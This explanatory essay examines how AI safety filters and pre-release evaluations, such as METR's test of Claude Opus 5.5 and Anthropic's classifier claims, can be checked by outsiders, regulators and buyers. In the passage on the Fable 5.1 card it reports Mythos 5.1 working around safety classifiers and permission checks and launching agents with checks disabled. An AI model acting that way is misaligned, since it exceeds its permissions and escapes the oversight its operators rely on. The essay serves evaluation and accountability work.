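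SaferAI's assessment is a single evaluation with subjective judgments, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Other raters have ranked companies differently. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas a project called AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%, probably because it also counted safety research and other conduct. To make their work easier to check, Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

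### What outsiders tested in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. A buyer could easily assume that these tests covered the safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, instead asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026). It had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR says the work was not meant to verify that Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, and the summary doesn't assess the model's alignment.

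Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about the model's research abilities. METR's work is a new outside test of a closely related question and may strengthen that conclusion, but it provides no evidence about how many harmful requests the filters catch.

METR describes its independence unusually clearly. It worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A developer can have good reasons to review a draft, such as correcting mistakes or removing confidential details, but readers can't tell which sentences changed. If the developer published a list of the changes, with sensitive details removed, that would solve most of this problem and make any promise not to interfere with findings easier to believe.

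A buyer has to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 to learn about the filters themselves. It describes the pre-release tests, and four statements in its summary are about the filters.

| Statement about Opus 5.5 | Figure in the summary | What another team would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 | None | The attacks, the time allowed and the results for both models |
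| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | None | The definition of "critical" and the amount of effort spent looking |
| The safety margin against jailbreaks is temporarily wider while Anthropic works to reduce the classifiers' false positive rate | None | A set of harmless requests, the label policy and the threshold |
| The biological safeguards are the same as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | None | The exact versions, and test results with each model |

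In the summary, Anthropic doesn't credit any of these statements to an outside tester or give a recall or false positive rate for the classifiers. A second team with only the summary would therefore have no figure to replicate. That team could attack the safeguards and report what it found, but Anthropic could reasonably describe a good or a bad result as consistent with "comparably robust". Publishing a figure might help attackers, but Anthropic could at least show it to reviewers in confidence, as under the controlled tier that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

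Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 connects Opus 5.5 to some outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers external and internal tests of how well the cyber safeguards resist attack. Anthropic also reported internal and external red-teaming for the earlier Fable 5, and called its cyber classifiers effective. These new tests are useful, but they support a claim about Opus 5.5 only if Anthropic's comparison between the models is right. They were also part of the evidence for Anthropic's original claims, so those claims will not have been replicated until a team tests them again after publication.

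A second check on the Opus 5.5 filters would be especially valuable because the model itself provides less protection than earlier ones in at least one setting. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped with legitimate security work more often.

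Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. It also says that false positives, which it defines as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", are less common than when Fable 5 launched. By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose isn't a false positive, although the customer who sent it would probably count it as one.

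Suppose a security firm sends 1,000 harmless questions and the classifier blocks 60, of which 45 fall within the deliberate safety margin. Anthropic's definition excludes those 45, leaving 15 false positives among 955 questions, or 1.6%. The firm counts all 60, or 6%. Both figures are correct under their own label policies, but the firm needs the 6% figure to plan its work.

The Fable 5.1 card also describes a failure that a test on users' prompts would miss. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. In very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. On a service that produces a million completions a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 100 cases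 a day. A tester has to run the model and the classifier together on long tasks to find such behaviour before release.

With Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, according to Help Net Security's trade-press article *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The article gives no error rates for the classifier, but reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations can't identify every possible failure before deployment.

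### What official guidance asks evaluators to do

Official guidance gives much more detail than companies' promises do about how to make a test repeatable. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it covers testing what models can do rather than testing filters.

NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, but also asked for comments from people who only read the reports, such as procurement specialists. It plans to issue voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later, and nothing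 in the programme requires a company to have its results replicated.

The draft was still the version in circulation in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) linked to it from its best-practice document. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The best-practice document is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It excludes safeguard testing, even automated tests of whether a model refuses a request, and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

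Much of its advice would nevertheless suit a filter test with a fixed set of labelled prompts. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators

- keep every input and output, and the full record of any automated judge's decisions;
- record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings;
- note whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- document each change they make to the test while developing it, with the reason and the effect.

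NAAIMES also describes preregistration as best practice. The evaluators write and approve the plan and draft the results report before they get the model running.

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to run a few items first, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. A provider can serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of a software bug or a wrongly configured prompt format. This check comes close to replication and is a sensible way to catch set-up errors, such as the unread answers that probably lowered Granite Guardian's score in Young's test.

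The same advice can mislead a team checking the developer's figure. If the team looks for mistakes only when its result disagrees with the published one, it will tend to correct the mistakes that cause disagreement and leave the others. Suppose a developer reports 95% recall, and an outside team finds that the filter catches 176 of 200 harmful prompts, or 88%. The team rereads the 24 misses, decides that 10 have doubtful labels and drops them. Recall rises to 176 of 190, or 92.6%. If the team had also reread the 176 catches and dropped 40 with doubtful labels, recall would have been 136 of 150, or 90.7%. A fair procedure applies the same checks to misses and catches, whatever the first result was.

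The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force than either of these documents. As Stelling and colleagues explain, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the test measured what it was supposed to, without errors in the method) and external validity (the result carries over to real conditions).

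A developer can make a test reproducible without anyone reproducing it. The Code also asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff, with exceptions such as when a model is similar in safety to one already assessed or when the company can't find a suitable evaluator. An independent evaluator may repeat one of the company's tests or run a different one. The safety chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a company that sells only a small stand-alone filter would normally fall outside it.

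The Code appears to affect what developers do. Anthropic says it works with external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with both the Code and a California law. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the evaluators' findings contribute to the company's risk assessments and its decision to launch. Anthropic still ran most of that model's evaluations itself.

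### Laws, audits and pledges

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law can make a promise of outside replication enforceable, but only if the developer makes one. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer "we may invite outside parties to repeat selected tests" to "an outside party will repeat our safeguard tests before release", even if the company intends to do the latter.

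Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor can make useful checks without rerunning a filter's test, such as confirming that the published threshold matches the one in use or that the company recorded the tests the filter failed. The auditor would have to commission new data to verify a claimed recall of 95%. How much the audits reveal about classifiers will depend on whether auditors do this.

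Companies also made voluntary pledges in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

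Embedded evaluators could do things that someone with a ten-day account can't, such as count how many thresholds the developer tried before publishing a score, look for abandoned tests, and rescore the saved outputs. This would help them reproduce a result and detect selective reporting. They would be less able to replicate the result with independent materials if they used the company's data, label policy and software every day. The best arrangement for a filter might be to have an embedded evaluator examine the original test and a separate team collect new prompts.

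Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Force | Does it require anyone to replicate a stated result? |
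|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | No |
| NAAIMES best practice | Voluntary; excludes safeguard tests | No, though it advises comparing early results with the developer's |
| EU Code of Practice | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | No; tests must be reproducible, and outside evaluators may choose other tests |
| California SB-53 | Law | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
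| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Not merely by requiring an audit; it depends on what the auditors must do |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | No such duty in the pledges as reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No such duty in the accord as reported |

The FTC's order against Workado is binding, while the UK AI Security Institute's principles are only recommendations. Neither requires a developer to wait for a second evaluation result before release.

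### How buyers check a filter

Little systematic evidence exists on how buyers choose safety filters, and much of it comes from vendors. The cheapest method is to read model cards and leaderboards. Even large developers do this for their competitors' products. Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, although it ran some of the tests itself.

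Copying scores is reasonable if the copy names its source, but it can make one measurement look like several. A vendor may publish an F1 of 86%, a competitor may copy it into a comparison table, and a leaderboard may list it too. A buyer who finds the figure in all three places has still seen only one test result. Scores that match to the decimal point are a warning sign, because a test on new prompts would almost certainly have produced a slightly different score.

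A buyer with some technical staff can rerun a public test set. NAAIMES advises evaluators to survey public benchmarks first, and says the testing programs Inspect and Moonshot come with many already installed. According to NIST, automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. If the vendor reported a score on the same benchmark, rerunning it can reveal a wrong version or setting, but not contamination or a mismatch with the buyer's own traffic.

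Users sometimes test a hosted classifier that they can't download. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test of how often the classifier on Fable 5 blocks harmless academic questions. The questions came from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a control. If Fable 5 refuses a question that the control answers, the new classifier is a likely reason, but if both refuse, the cause may be something else. The test comes with a warning that the rates apply only to the time of testing, because Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

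A dated test like this could later help replicate Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Nobody can now test the launch version if Anthropic has since changed it, but a user who saved the questions and answers has a baseline. If the old classifier wrongly blocked 4% of such questions and the new one blocks 3%, each test would need about 5,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, and asking both versions the same ones would usually reduce the number needed. The result would apply to exam questions, and a laboratory or a security firm might see a different change.

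Larger customers can test a product on their own work. Help Net Security quotes Deloitte Consulting's chief information officer as saying that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of the known bugs in the firm's code reviews and raised fewer false alarms than Opus 5 at high effort, which caught 56%. This is a customer's statement in publicity for a product launch, and it concerns finding bugs, not blocking harmful requests. It also omits the number of bugs and the false alarm rates. If the two samples were independent, chance could plausibly explain the gap with 50 bugs (36 caught versus 28), but would be an unlikely explanation with 200. A customer that tests a filter on its own traffic should record the sample size and false alarm rates, even if it never publishes them.

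A small company can estimate a filter's false positive rate on real traffic without much work. It can run the filter on 1,000 logged requests, without letting it block anything, and have staff read only the requests it flags. Suppose the filter flags 14 and staff judge that one of them breaks the rules. If only about 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, nearly all the unflagged requests are harmless, so the false positive rate is about 13 in 999, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.2%. Measuring recall still requires a separate set of harmful requests.

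When the filter is part of a hosted service, the company also has to decide what to count as a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks on Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A harmless security question that triggers the safeguard may therefore be answered by Opus 4.8 rather than refused, and a test that counts only refusals will miss that false alarm.

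Two customers can also get different protections under the same model name. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals and biologists apply for broader access. It also has a safeguard that stops users from editing the model's earlier context, but this applies only to Opus 5.5 accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the safeguard to make its models harder to copy, but it could also change the result of an attack that relies on editing earlier parts of the conversation. A buyer should therefore run its test from the account it will use in production and record the account's creation date and access level with the results.
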